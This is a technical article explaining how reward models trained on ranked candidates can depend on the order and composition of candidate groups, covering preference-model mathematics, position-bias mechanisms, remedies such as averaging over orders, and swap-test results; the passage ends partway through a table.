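# Order and group-composition invariance in reward models trained on ranked candidates

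## How reward models learn from ranked candidates

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. Developers use it as a cheap substitute for human judgement, both to pick the best of a language model's answers and to provide the signal that trains a language model to write better ones. The second use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

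Reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators rank several candidate answers to one prompt from best to worst. Some reward models score each answer alone, while others process several answers together. A model that processes them together can rate the same answer differently when the order of the candidates changes or another candidate is replaced.

### Collecting the rankings

OpenAI set out what is now the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT. Labelers first write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers fine-tune a language model on them. Labelers then rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn more reward. OpenAI hired about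 40 contractors, showed them four to nine responses at a time, and trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The OpenAI team found that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated (each response appears in K−1 of them). Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example prevented this overfitting. It also reduced computation, since the model then processes each response only once.

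An annotated group is the set of candidates that annotators rank together for one prompt. Group sizes vary a lot. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines five datasets. One has four responses per prompt, one has between two and eight, and three have two.

InstructGPT's final step used PPO, while several newer systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the language model in training, and a reward model scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

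GRPO uses only how an answer compares with the others sampled for the same prompt, so developers often sample many more answers per prompt than with PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 per question.

### From a ranking to a score

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives each candidate a positive worth $w$, and the probability that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ is

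$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}$$

A neural reward model outputs a score $s$, which can be any number, and the candidate's worth is $e^s$. The probability that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ is then $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}} - s_{\text{loser}})$, which is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

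The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a full ranking. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for robots, describes it as repeatedly choosing the best remaining item. For candidates numbered in the order of the ranking, the likelihood is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_{i+1} + \dots + w_K}$$

With two candidates this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

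Take three candidates A, B and C with worths 4, 2 and 1. The pairwise probabilities and losses (in natural logarithms) are:

| Comparison | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 4/6 = 0.667 | 0.405 |
| A beats C | 4/5 = 0.800 | 0.223 |
| B beats C | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.405 |

Suppose candidates A, B and C have exponentiated rewards of 4, 2 and 1, and an annotator ranks them in that order. The average pairwise loss, which was used to train InstructGPT's reward model, is 0.345. Under Plackett-Luce, A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking has probability 8/21, or 0.381, and a loss of 0.965. The reverse ranking has probability 1/7 × 2/6, or 0.048. If the annotator instead puts A first and ties B with C, Lee and colleagues add the probabilities of the two strict rankings that fit, which gives 8/21 + 4/21 = 4/7.

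Developers can train on the full ranking or split it into pairs. Splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* points out. If the three pairs in the example were independent contests, the chance of all three going the expected way would be 0.667 × 0.8 × 0.667, or 0.356, not 0.381. Independent contests can also end in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no ranking allows.

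Both formulas assume that each candidate has one fixed worth, whatever else is in the group. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from preferences without a separate reward model, states this as the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the value of a hidden reward.

### Reading candidates alone or together

A pointwise reward model takes the prompt and one candidate and returns a score. InstructGPT's reward model does this with a final layer that outputs a single number. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a pointwise model to write a critique of the candidate and then a score.

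A joint reward model takes two or more candidates in one input, and some joint models give each candidate a score. In Lee and colleagues' system, a language model writes an evaluation of every candidate, and a second model reads the prompt, the candidates and the evaluation and then scores each candidate. The model in *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores all the candidates in a single pass without a written evaluation.

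Other joint models output a judgment on a pair of candidates. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical judge prompt, which asks a language model to answer A or B for the better candidate, or C for a tie.

Still others return a ranking, usually as text. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a model to write its reasoning, a score for each candidate and a ranking. *RankBuffer* (2026) prompts its judge to list every candidate's identifier exactly once, from worst to best. The Ranking Reward Model in *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) outputs the order through a classification layer, without writing any text.

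Reading candidates together lets a reward model compare them directly. Niu and colleagues argue that scores given in isolation lack comparative context, so sorting by them can produce a wrong ranking. Reading candidates together can also reduce computation. A pointwise model needs eight passes to score eight candidates, and it processes the prompt again in every pass, which takes a lot of computation when the prompt includes a video. Judging every pair takes 28 passes. A joint model needs only one pass for all eight, although the input is longer.

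The benefit of direct comparison is disputed because comparison can also magnify differences that should not count. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. Four language models acting as judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the pair, and in about 9% when they scored each answer alone. The experiment tested style rather than order or grouping, but it is evidence against the assumption that more context always gives a better verdict. Song and colleagues object that the scores of a model that reads the whole list can shift when the list changes, which bears more directly on order and grouping.

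### Order invariance

A model is order-invariant if it returns the same verdict however someone lists the candidates. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, give a formal definition. They study decision models, which choose among listed options and are not reward models, but the definition carries over. Let $\pi$ be an order of the candidates and $p(a \mid x, \pi)$ the probability that the model gives to candidate $a$ for prompt $x$ under that order. Order invariance requires

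$$p(a \mid x, \pi) = p(a \mid x, \pi') \quad \text{for every candidate } a \text{ and all orders } \pi, \pi'$$

For a reward model, read "score" in place of "probability". A violation looks like this:

- Listed as A, B, C: the model puts A first.
- Listed as C, B, A: the model puts C first.

Liu and colleagues mostly work with a weaker condition, which requires only that the winner stay the same when the candidates are reordered. A model that gives A a 90% chance of winning in one order and 55% in another meets this condition if A wins both times, but it fails the stricter one because the probability changes. The weaker condition is enough for picking the best answer, but the stricter one matters for GRPO, which uses the scores themselves.

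The flip rate measures how far a model is from order invariance. In the version Liu and colleagues use, it is the share of pairs of orders that produce different winners, averaged over all prompts. Three candidates have 6 possible orders, which make 15 pairs of orders. If A wins under four orders and B under the other two, 4 × 2 = 8 of the 15 pairs produce different winners, and the flip rate for that prompt is 0.53. With two candidates there are only two orders, so the flip rate is the share of prompts where swapping the candidates changes the winner. Eight candidates have 40,320 orders, so Liu and colleagues test a small sample in which every candidate takes every position once.

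A low flip rate does not make a model accurate. A model that always picks the worst candidate has a flip rate of zero.

### Group-composition invariance

A model has group-composition invariance if its relative verdict on two candidates stays the same when other candidates join the group, leave it or change. Write $s(a \mid x, S)$ for the score of candidate $a$ when the model reads the group $S$. For any two groups $S$ and $S'$ that both contain $a$ and $b$, the condition is

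$$s(a \mid x, S) > s(b \mid x, S) \iff s(a \mid x, S') > s(b \mid x, S')$$

Tripathi and colleagues test for violations of this form:

- In the group A, B, C: the model prefers A to B.
- In the group A, B, D: the model prefers B to A.

A and B stay in the same positions in both lists, because otherwise their order, rather than the new candidate, could cause a reversal.

A stricter condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), comes from the theory of choice. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, state it as a rule about odds: for all groups $S$ and $S'$ that contain both $a$ and $b$,

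$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{P(a \mid S')}{P(b \mid S')}$$

Here $P(a \mid S)$ is the probability that someone picks $a$ from the group $S$. The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models always satisfy IIA. If A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, A is picked first with probability 4/7 and B with probability 2/7, so the odds of A over B are 2 to 1. Removing C changes the probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3 but leaves the odds the same. For scores, IIA means that the gap between two candidates stays the same whatever else is in the group, while the weaker condition only requires that the same candidate stay ahead.

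### Pointwise models and their labels

A pointwise model is invariant to order and group composition at scoring time because its input contains only one candidate. Sensitivity to either therefore arises in joint models, and in the labels that people or model judges produce when they look at several candidates at once.

Those labels can mislead a pointwise model too. Xu and colleagues show why with a question about pets. Half of a population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, and the options are "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option splits the cat lovers evenly between "cat" and "feline", so "cat" drops to 25% while "dog" stays at 50%. The odds of "dog" over "cat" rise from even to 2 to 1 even though nobody's preference between dogs and cats has changed, which violates IIA.

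The same thing can happen with answers from language models. Xu and colleagues trained a standard reward model on queries with one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller ones from GPT-4. The reward model learned to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher, even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the fuller style. Their votes split among the three full answers, so each gets about 23%, while the short answer gets 30%. The short answer therefore gets the highest score under a formula that assigns each answer one fixed value. Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced when annotators compare only two answers at a time, which is the most common approach.

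*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a related reversal in a simulation. With two options in the preference data, RLHF favoured the one that the majority preferred. With a third option added, it gave almost all the probability to the other original option. This violates IIA in the sense used in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The dependence comes from the training data, so a model can have it even if it never reads two candidates together.

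## The mathematics of order and group dependence

Training data can make a joint reward model depend on order or group composition. The model's architecture can also make it depend on order, even when the data are balanced.

### The order shortcut

Suppose a reward model reads two candidates and outputs $p$, the probability that the first is better. In 70% of its training pairs, the better candidate comes first.

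If the first answer wins a share $q$ of some class of pairs, the model's average loss on that class is $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. The loss is smallest when $p = q$, so the loss-minimising model outputs the true frequency. For pairs whose content gives no clue about which answer wins, that frequency is 0.7, or $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ in log-odds.

When the content does give a clue, Bayes' rule adds the two pieces of evidence:

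$$\text{log-odds(first is better)} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} + \ln(\text{content odds for the first})$$

This assumes that the 70% skew applies equally to every kind of pair. If the content of a pair favours one answer by 60 to 40, that preference is 0.41 in log-odds.

| Position of the stronger answer | Content | Slot | Total | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | −0.41 | +0.85 | +0.44 | 61% |
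| First | +0.41 | +0.85 | +1.25 | 78% |

The model picks the first answer in both orders, as it will for any pair where the content evidence is weaker than 70 to 30. On data with the same skew, this is the best possible prediction, so a test set with that skew would not reveal a problem.

With more candidates, each slot gets its own bonus. If the best of four answers is in the first slot 40% of the time and in each other slot 20% of the time, the first slot's bonus is $\ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69$ larger than each of the others.

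A constant bonus is easy to remove. PriDe, a method from Liu and colleagues, estimates a model's preference for each slot by running a small share of the items (typically 5%) in several orders, then divides that preference out of every prediction. In the example above, this subtracts 0.85 and restores the 60:40 verdict. PriDe cannot remove a bias that varies from prompt to prompt.

### Why balanced data does not suffice

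If developers place the better answer first in exactly half of the pairs, the overall bonus disappears, but a bias can remain in parts of the data. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of maths and writing prompts, and the better answer comes first in 70% of the maths prompts and 30% of the writing prompts. The order is balanced overall, but a model that can tell maths from writing will learn a bonus of +0.85 for maths and −0.85 for writing.

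Truly random ordering removes this too, because the slot then carries no information about quality for any kind of prompt, so the best possible predictor is order-invariant. A real model only approximates that predictor, and the usual architecture does not treat the slots alike.

Most language models are causal transformers, in which each token can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Yang and colleagues' joint reward model puts all the candidates in one sequence and computes each candidate's score at that candidate's last token. The first candidate's score therefore depends only on the prompt and that candidate, while the last candidate's score can also depend on all the others.

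Write $f(A)$ for the score of A in the first slot and $g(A, B)$ for the score of B when it follows A. The gap between A and B is then:

- with A first: $f(A) - g(A, B)$
- with B first: $g(B, A) - f(B)$

For A to get the same score in both orders, $g(B, A)$ must equal $f(A)$ whatever B is. The model would have to ignore the earlier candidate, which defeats the purpose of reading them together.

A weaker requirement, that only the gap stay the same, is enough to keep the winning probabilities the same. This requires $f(A) + f(B) = g(A, B) + g(B, A)$. A model can meet this condition and still compare the candidates, for example if seeing A first lowers B's score by exactly as much as seeing B first raises A's. But the architecture doesn't enforce the equality, so training has to produce it for every possible pair.

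Suppose A contains a subtle error that becomes obvious next to B's correct solution. If B comes first, the model has already processed it when scoring A and can lower A's score. If A comes first, its score is fixed before B appears, and the model can only compensate by raising B's score. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training to prevent position bias. This balances the labels across positions, but the model still scores whichever response comes first before processing the others.

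Some joint models produce their output at the end of the input, where the final token can attend to every candidate. The asymmetry remains because the model still processes each candidate without access to later ones. Letting all tokens attend to each other would remove this asymmetry, but position information would still distinguish the slots.

Theoretical work suggests that causal attention also affects how much influence each position has. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking biases attention towards early positions. This effect grows with depth because later layers use representations that already contain information from early tokens. Some common position encodings favour nearby tokens, which partly offsets the bias. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds residual connections, which carry each token's own representation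 from layer to layer, to the analysis. It finds that the combined influence is often U-shaped, with the middle of the input having the least influence. Its predictions closely matched measured influence across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

These results explain why a model might treat slots differently, but they do not predict which slot it will favour, because a candidate in an influential slot could gain or lose from the extra weight.

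### The group shortcut

A joint model can also learn cues that describe how a candidate relates to the others in its group. Suppose every annotated group contains three answers from strong models and one from a weak model, and the weak answer is visibly different from the rest and loses 90% of its comparisons with them. By the same reasoning as for order, the loss-minimising model subtracts $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ from the score of whichever answer is unlike the rest.

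Now take two answers A and B, where the content favours A by 70 to 30.

- **A is the odd one out.** The other two candidates resemble B. The odds of A over B are 7/3 × 1/9, or 0.26, so A wins 21% of the time.
- **B is the odd one out.** The other two candidates resemble A. The odds are 7/3 × 9, or 21, so A wins 95% of the time.

Neither A nor B has changed. The calculation assumes that the cue and the content are separate evidence, so it overstates the effect if the model can already identify a weak answer from its content.

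Length can work the same way. A pointwise model can learn that long answers tend to be good, but this bias doesn't depend on the group. A joint model can learn to give a bonus to the longest answer in the group. Suppose that bonus is 0.85, A has 300 words, B has 200, and B would win 60% of the time on content alone. When only these two are compared, A gets the bonus and wins 61% of the time. If a 500-word answer C is added, C gets the bonus instead, and B moves ahead of A.

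A fixed group size makes this cue harder to unlearn. If every training group has four answers, the model learns how well being the longest of four predicts quality. The data contain no groups of two or eight, and no pair of answers that appears both with and without a longer answer in the group.

Some labelling schemes could encourage such cues. Niu and colleagues label the training groups for their ranking model so that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. If most groups contain seven correct answers and one incorrect one, a model can do well by ranking the minority answer last. On a hard prompt where seven answers share the same mistake, this rule puts the only correct answer last.

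Evaluation data can have the same regularity. Yang and colleagues built an image benchmark in which annotators ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts. Every group of answers came from the same eight models, which range from GPT-5 to LLaVA-7B, so a reward model could score well by recognising each model's style. For their main results, they use a less predictable version that draws four of the eight answers at random, which allows 70 combinations.

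Multiple-choice tests provide evidence that language models use relations between options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) studies models that see the options without the question. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, a model may pick the even one because it differs from the others.

However, a model that answers correctly without the question has not necessarily used a shallow cue. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question is probably about recycling. The toolkit therefore reports a shortcut only if models answer correctly from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. Both papers study multiple-choice questions, so they show that language models can use group cues but do not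 measure how often reward models do.

### Luce's theorem and its extension to order

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom in 1959. Take a group $T$ and a smaller group $S$ inside it. For every candidate $a$ in $S$, the axiom requires

$$P(a \mid T) = P(a \mid S) \times P(S \mid T)$$

where $P(S \mid T)$ is the probability that the choice from $T$ falls somewhere in $S$. With worths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the chance of picking A from all three is 4/7. The chance of picking A or B is 6/7, the chance of picking A from those two is 2/3, and 6/7 × 2/3 = 4/7. The axiom is equivalent to IIA, so it keeps the odds between two candidates fixed.

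Luce's theorem states that if every candidate has a positive probability, the axiom holds if and only if each candidate has a fixed positive worth and its probability is its share of the total worth. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, extend this to listed options. Their paper is about decision models, but the mathematics applies to any model that returns a probability for each candidate. According to their Proposition 2.4, such a model is order-invariant and satisfies the choice axiom in every context if and only if

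$$P(a \mid x, \text{listing}) = \frac{e^{s(x, a)}}{\sum_{b \in S} e^{s(x, b)}}$$

where the score $s(x, a)$ depends on the prompt $x$ and the candidate $a$ alone. This formula is called a softmax.

One direction of the proof is short. If the formula holds, the sum is the same in any order, so the model is order-invariant. The odds of $a$ over $b$ are $e^{s(x,a) - s(x,b)}$, which don't depend on any other candidate, so the choice axiom also holds.

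The other direction takes five steps:

1. Order invariance means that the listing has no effect, so the probabilities depend only on the prompt and on which candidates are in the group.
2. Choose any candidate $r$ as a reference and give it a worth of 1. Define the worth $v(a)$ of every other candidate as its odds against $r$ when the group contains only those two.
3. Put $a$, $b$ and $r$ in one group. By the choice axiom, the odds of $a$ over $r$ are still $v(a)$ and the odds of $b$ over $r$ are still $v(b)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of $a$ over $b$, which are $v(a)/v(b)$.
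4. By the choice axiom again, those odds hold in every group that contains $a$ and $b$. The probabilities in a group are therefore proportional to the worths, and since they add up to 1, each is $v(a)$ divided by the total.
5. Set $s(x, a) = \ln v(a)$. This gives the formula.

Suppose a model gives A an 80% chance against C and B a two-thirds chance against C. If C's worth is set to 1, A's worth is 4 and B's is 2. The model must then give A a two-thirds chance against B in every group. If it gives A 75% in a direct comparison with B, it violates the axiom.

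Group-composition invariance is weaker than IIA but still greatly limits how a model can use comparisons among candidates. Any three candidates can appear in one group, where their scores cannot form a cycle. If a model ranks each pair the same way in every group, its pairwise rankings cannot form a cycle either, so it has one fixed ranking of the candidates for each prompt. Other candidates in the group can change the gap between two candidates' scores but cannot reverse their order. A joint model that uses a third candidate to correct its ranking of two others therefore violates both conditions.

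The theorem restricts only the output, so a model that reads all the candidates together could in principle produce the required output by ignoring the other candidates when it scores each one. Teng and colleagues explain that a transformer is guaranteed to produce this output if no token that contributes to a candidate's score attends to another candidate, and if a candidate's position numbers don't depend on its place in the list. Isolated-candidate attention, in which each candidate attends to the prompt but not to other candidates, can meet both requirements if the model also computes each score without using a token that attends to several candidates. Prism-1 is a decision model of this kind.

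Sorting the candidates alphabetically before the model reads them makes the model order-invariant, because every ordering of the same candidates becomes the same input. It does not make the model invariant to group composition, because a new candidate shifts the position of every candidate that comes after it in the alphabet, and the model still takes all of them as input.

Both conditions are design choices that do not suit every task. Teng and colleagues note that the conditions fit poorly when the right answer depends on the other options, as it does with "none of the above".

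Duplicates are another difficult case. If A has a two-thirds chance of being chosen over B, adding an exact copy of A gives each copy a 2/5 chance and leaves B with 1/5. The total chance of choosing either copy of A is then 80%, up from 67%, although the choice has not really changed. Only the probabilities change, while the scores of A and B stay the same. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) describes a related case without this problem. With equal numbers of identical cups of coffee, tea and milk, the total chance of choosing coffee is the same as with one cup of each.

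### Rankings of smaller groups

Subgroup resampling draws some candidates from a ranked group and trains on the order they inherit from it. This is sound only if the inherited ranking is a fair substitute for the one annotators would have given the smaller group, which it is under the Plackett-Luce model.

The six possible rankings of A, B and C, with worths 4, 2 and 1, show this:

| Ranking | Probability | Order of A and B |
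|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/21 | A first |
| A, C, B | 4/21 | A first |
| C, A, B | 2/21 | A first |
| B, A, C | 8/35 | B first |
| B, C, A | 2/35 | B first |
| C, B, A | 1/21 | B first |

The probabilities of the rankings with A ahead of B add up to 14/21, or two-thirds, which is also the chance that A beats B when C is absent. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the general formula. The probability of a ranking on any subset is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings that agree with it, and this sum equals the Plackett-Luce probability for the subset with the same worths.

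In the general proof, each candidate gets a value equal to the logarithm of its worth plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). Sorting the candidates by value produces a Plackett-Luce ranking. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that removing some candidates leaves the relative order of the others unchanged. The remaining values are still independent Gumbel values with the same worths, so their order is also a Plackett-Luce ranking.

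The result holds only if developers choose the subgroup without looking at the ranking. Suppose they always keep the top two of three candidates. The top two are A then B with probability 8/21, and B then A with probability 8/35. A therefore wins 62.5% of those pairs rather than 66.7%, and a model trained on them would underestimate the gap between A and B.

Subset consistency is weaker than IIA. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* notes that one can take other distributions over full rankings and define the smaller rankings by deleting candidates. The result is consistent by construction but need not satisfy Luce's axiom. The pets example from Xu and colleagues, which violates IIA, shows the difference. If every cat lover ranks "dog" last, deleting "feline" from the full rankings leaves "dog" and "cat" even, which is correct for that pair.

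Subgroup resampling therefore requires each annotator to keep the same relative order of two answers when other answers are removed from the list, but it does not require people's choices to satisfy IIA. Whether annotators keep the same order is an empirical question.

If that assumption holds, resampling discourages the group shortcut. A ranking of eight candidates contains 247 subgroups of two or more, and each pair appears in 64 of them, always with the same label. A model that reverses A and B whenever a longer answer is added to the group will be wrong in some of those subgroups.

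Resampling can only draw subgroups from the annotated groups, which limits the mixes of answers it can produce. If each annotated group has three strong answers and one weak one, some subgroups have only strong answers, and others have one strong and one weak answer, so neither is the odd one out. No subgroup can have one strong answer and several weak ones.

Training only on pairs leaves behaviour in larger groups undetermined. Yellott studied models in which people choose the candidate with the highest noisy value. For pairs, Gumbel noise satisfies the choice axiom, but so do some other kinds of noise. When groups of three are included, only Gumbel noise does. Two models can therefore give the same choice probabilities for every pair but different ones for a group of three, so a good fit to pairwise data is not evidence of IIA.

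### Averaging over orders

Averaging can make any model order-invariant. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, define the average of an order-sensitive function over all orders of its inputs:

$$\bar{f}(a_1, \dots, a_K) = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\pi} f(a_{\pi(1)}, \dots, a_{\pi(K)})$$

Reordering the candidates only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the average is exactly invariant. For a reward model, $f$ is the score of a given candidate, wherever it appears in the list.

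In the two-candidate example, the stronger answer has a 39% chance of winning when it comes second and 78% when it comes first. Averaging these probabilities gives 58%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 60%, because the slot bonus raises the stronger answer's log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so it cancels out.

Averaging over every order takes 24 passes for four candidates and 40,320 for eight. Murphy and colleagues suggest reducing this number by applying the function to only a few candidates at a time. Averaging over all ordered pairs of eight candidates takes 56 passes and is still exactly order-invariant, but it cannot capture patterns that involve three or more candidates. Averaging over a random sample of orders also takes fewer passes, but as Liu and colleagues point out, it is order-invariant only in expectation, so two different samples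 can lead to different verdicts.

Another option is to rotate the list so that each candidate takes each slot once, which needs only $K$ passes. For four candidates the rotations are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Averaging the log-probabilities over them cancels a constant slot bonus, but the asymmetry of causal attention remains because A comes before B in three of the four lists. Starting from a different order, such as BACD, produces different rotations and may change the result.

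### Training on random orders

Shuffling applies the same idea during training, so it needs no extra passes at inference. Training presents each group in a random order and minimizes the average loss over orders, but it does not constrain the model's outputs to agree across orders.

Small disagreements between orders raise the loss very little. Suppose the correct odds for a pair are 60:40, and the model's log-odds are too high by 0.1 in one order and too low by 0.1 in the other. The average loss rises by about 0.001 from a minimum of 0.673. But a similar error is enough to change the winner when the correct odds are 52:48, or 0.08 in log-odds. Shuffling can therefore bring the loss close to its minimum and still leave flips among candidates of nearly equal quality.

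Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, make the relationship between training on reordered copies and averaging precise for a class of simple estimators that are linear in the data. For these, adding reordered copies to the training set gives the same result as training on the original data and averaging the finished estimator over the same orders. Their analysis has two main results:

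- **A few random orders give most of the statistical benefit.** The number needed is roughly $r / r_{\text{inv}}$, where $r$ is the number of free parameters and $r_{\text{inv}}$ is the number that remain if the function must be invariant. A weighted sum of one number per slot has eight parameters for eight slots, and only one if all the weights must be equal. About eight orders, up to a constant factor, would then do almost as well as all 40,320.
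- **Exact invariance needs every order.** If the class of functions is rich enough, no smaller set guarantees it.

Neural reward models are not linear in this sense, so these results suggest how they behave but don't prove it. The theory for neural networks is consistent with these results. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) notes that a single network trained on transformed copies is not guaranteed to obey the symmetry exactly, especially on inputs unlike the training data. The guarantee applies to the average of many networks trained from different random starting points. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes the learned symmetry as approximate in one network and exact only in expectation over those starting points.

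Shuffling and averaging can also be used together. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that when the loss is convex, averaging a model's outputs over all transformations never increases its expected error, even if the model was trained on transformed data. In the two-candidate example, if the stronger answer is correct, the loss is 0.25 in one order and 0.94 in the other, for an average of 0.59. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 58%, which has a loss of 0.54.

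### Why averaging over subsets does not deliver IIA

Averaging over subgroups generally does not remove dependence on the group, because a model can only average over the candidates it has. Averaging over orders removes dependence on order because every listing of the same eight candidates leads to the same 40,320 orders. A group of two and a group of three, however, have different subgroups, so their averages contain different terms.

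An example is the joint model that gives a bonus of 0.85 to the longest answer in the group. A has 300 words, B has 200 and C has 500, and B scores 0.41 higher than A on content. We average each candidate's score over every subgroup of two or more that contains it.

- **In the group A, B:** the only subgroup is the pair itself. A gets the full bonus and leads B by 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44.
- **In the group A, B, C:** three subgroups contain A, and A is the longest only in the one without C. Its average bonus is 0.28, and B leads by 0.41 − 0.28 = 0.13.

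Adding C still reverses the ranking of A and B. Averaging over pairs, as in Murphy and colleagues' less computationally intensive method, has the same limitation because each candidate's average depends on which other candidates are in the group.

The exceptions amount to scoring each candidate separately. One uses subgroups of a single candidate, which gives a pointwise model. Another compares every candidate with the same fixed set of reference answers. The resulting score depends only on the prompt and the candidate, much like the worth that Luce's proof defines through a single reference.

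## Tests that reorder the same candidates

A swap test is the most direct check of order invariance. Researchers give a model two candidates, record its verdict, then swap the candidates and run the model again. The prompt and candidates stay the same, so a change in the verdict comes from either the order or random variation between runs.

### Scoring a swap test

Each pair produces two verdicts, which researchers can summarise with three measures:

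- accuracy in each order, which is the share of pairs where the model picks the answer people preferred, counted separately for each listing
- the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the swap changes the verdict
- accuracy in both orders, which counts a pair only if the model picks the better answer both times.

The table gives the expected results for four imaginary models. The test set always lists the better answer first, and the swapped version lists it second.

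| Model | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second | Flip rate | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first slot | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Picks the shorter answer, which is better half the time | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the better answer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first three models all have an average accuracy of 50%, but their flip rates are 100%, 50% and 0%.

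If a model always picks a winner, then whenever its pick flips with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its average accuracy over the two orders therefore equals the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the flip rate. For example, a model with an average accuracy of 70% and a flip rate of 20% gets 60% of pairs right in both orders.

### Why one fixed order misleads

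A model that always picks the first answer scores 100% if the test set always lists the better answer first, and 0% if it always lists it second. Order also affects real judges, but less. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports judges' accuracy in both orders on HPDv3, a large set of human comparisons between AI-generated images. These judges are general-purpose models prompted to choose the better image, not trained reward models.

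| Judge | Original order | Swapped | Average | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 67.2% | 34.4% to 49.9% |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 72.4% | 44.8% to 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 53.2% to 61.5% |

The last column follows from the two accuracies. A judge can't be right in both orders more often than it is right in its worse order. And if Gemini is right on 91.7% of pairs in one order and 61.5% in the other, it must be right in both orders on at least 53.2% of pairs.

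Tested only in the original order, Gemini agrees with people on more than 90% of pairs, but it agrees with them in both orders on at most 61.5%. The gap between the orders is only slightly smaller for the more accurate judges, ranging from 34.6 points for Qwen to 30.2 for Gemini.

Listing each pair in a random order gives a fairer average but hides order dependence. A model that always picks the first slot scores about 50% on such a test set, and it still scores about 50% after every pair is swapped, even though all its choices have changed. A small accuracy gap between the two orders is therefore weak evidence of order invariance unless the better answer is mostly in one slot. The flip rate doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on where the better answer is.

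### Reward models for text

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an order test on five reward models. The paper's own model, Rubric-ARM, writes a list of criteria for the prompt and then judges two answers against it. Rubric-RM, an earlier model, works similarly. RRM-7B and two versions of RM-R1-7B, one built on a Qwen model and one on a DeepSeek model, write out their reasoning before they choose.

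Each model judged the same pairs three times: in the dataset's own order, with every pair swapped, and with each pair swapped or not at random. Results on two of the six test sets, both about following instructions, were:

| Model | PPE-IFEval, order 1 | Order 2 | Random | InfoBench, order 1 | Order 2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 68.2% |
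| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 54.8% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 81.8% | 69.9% | 71.3% |
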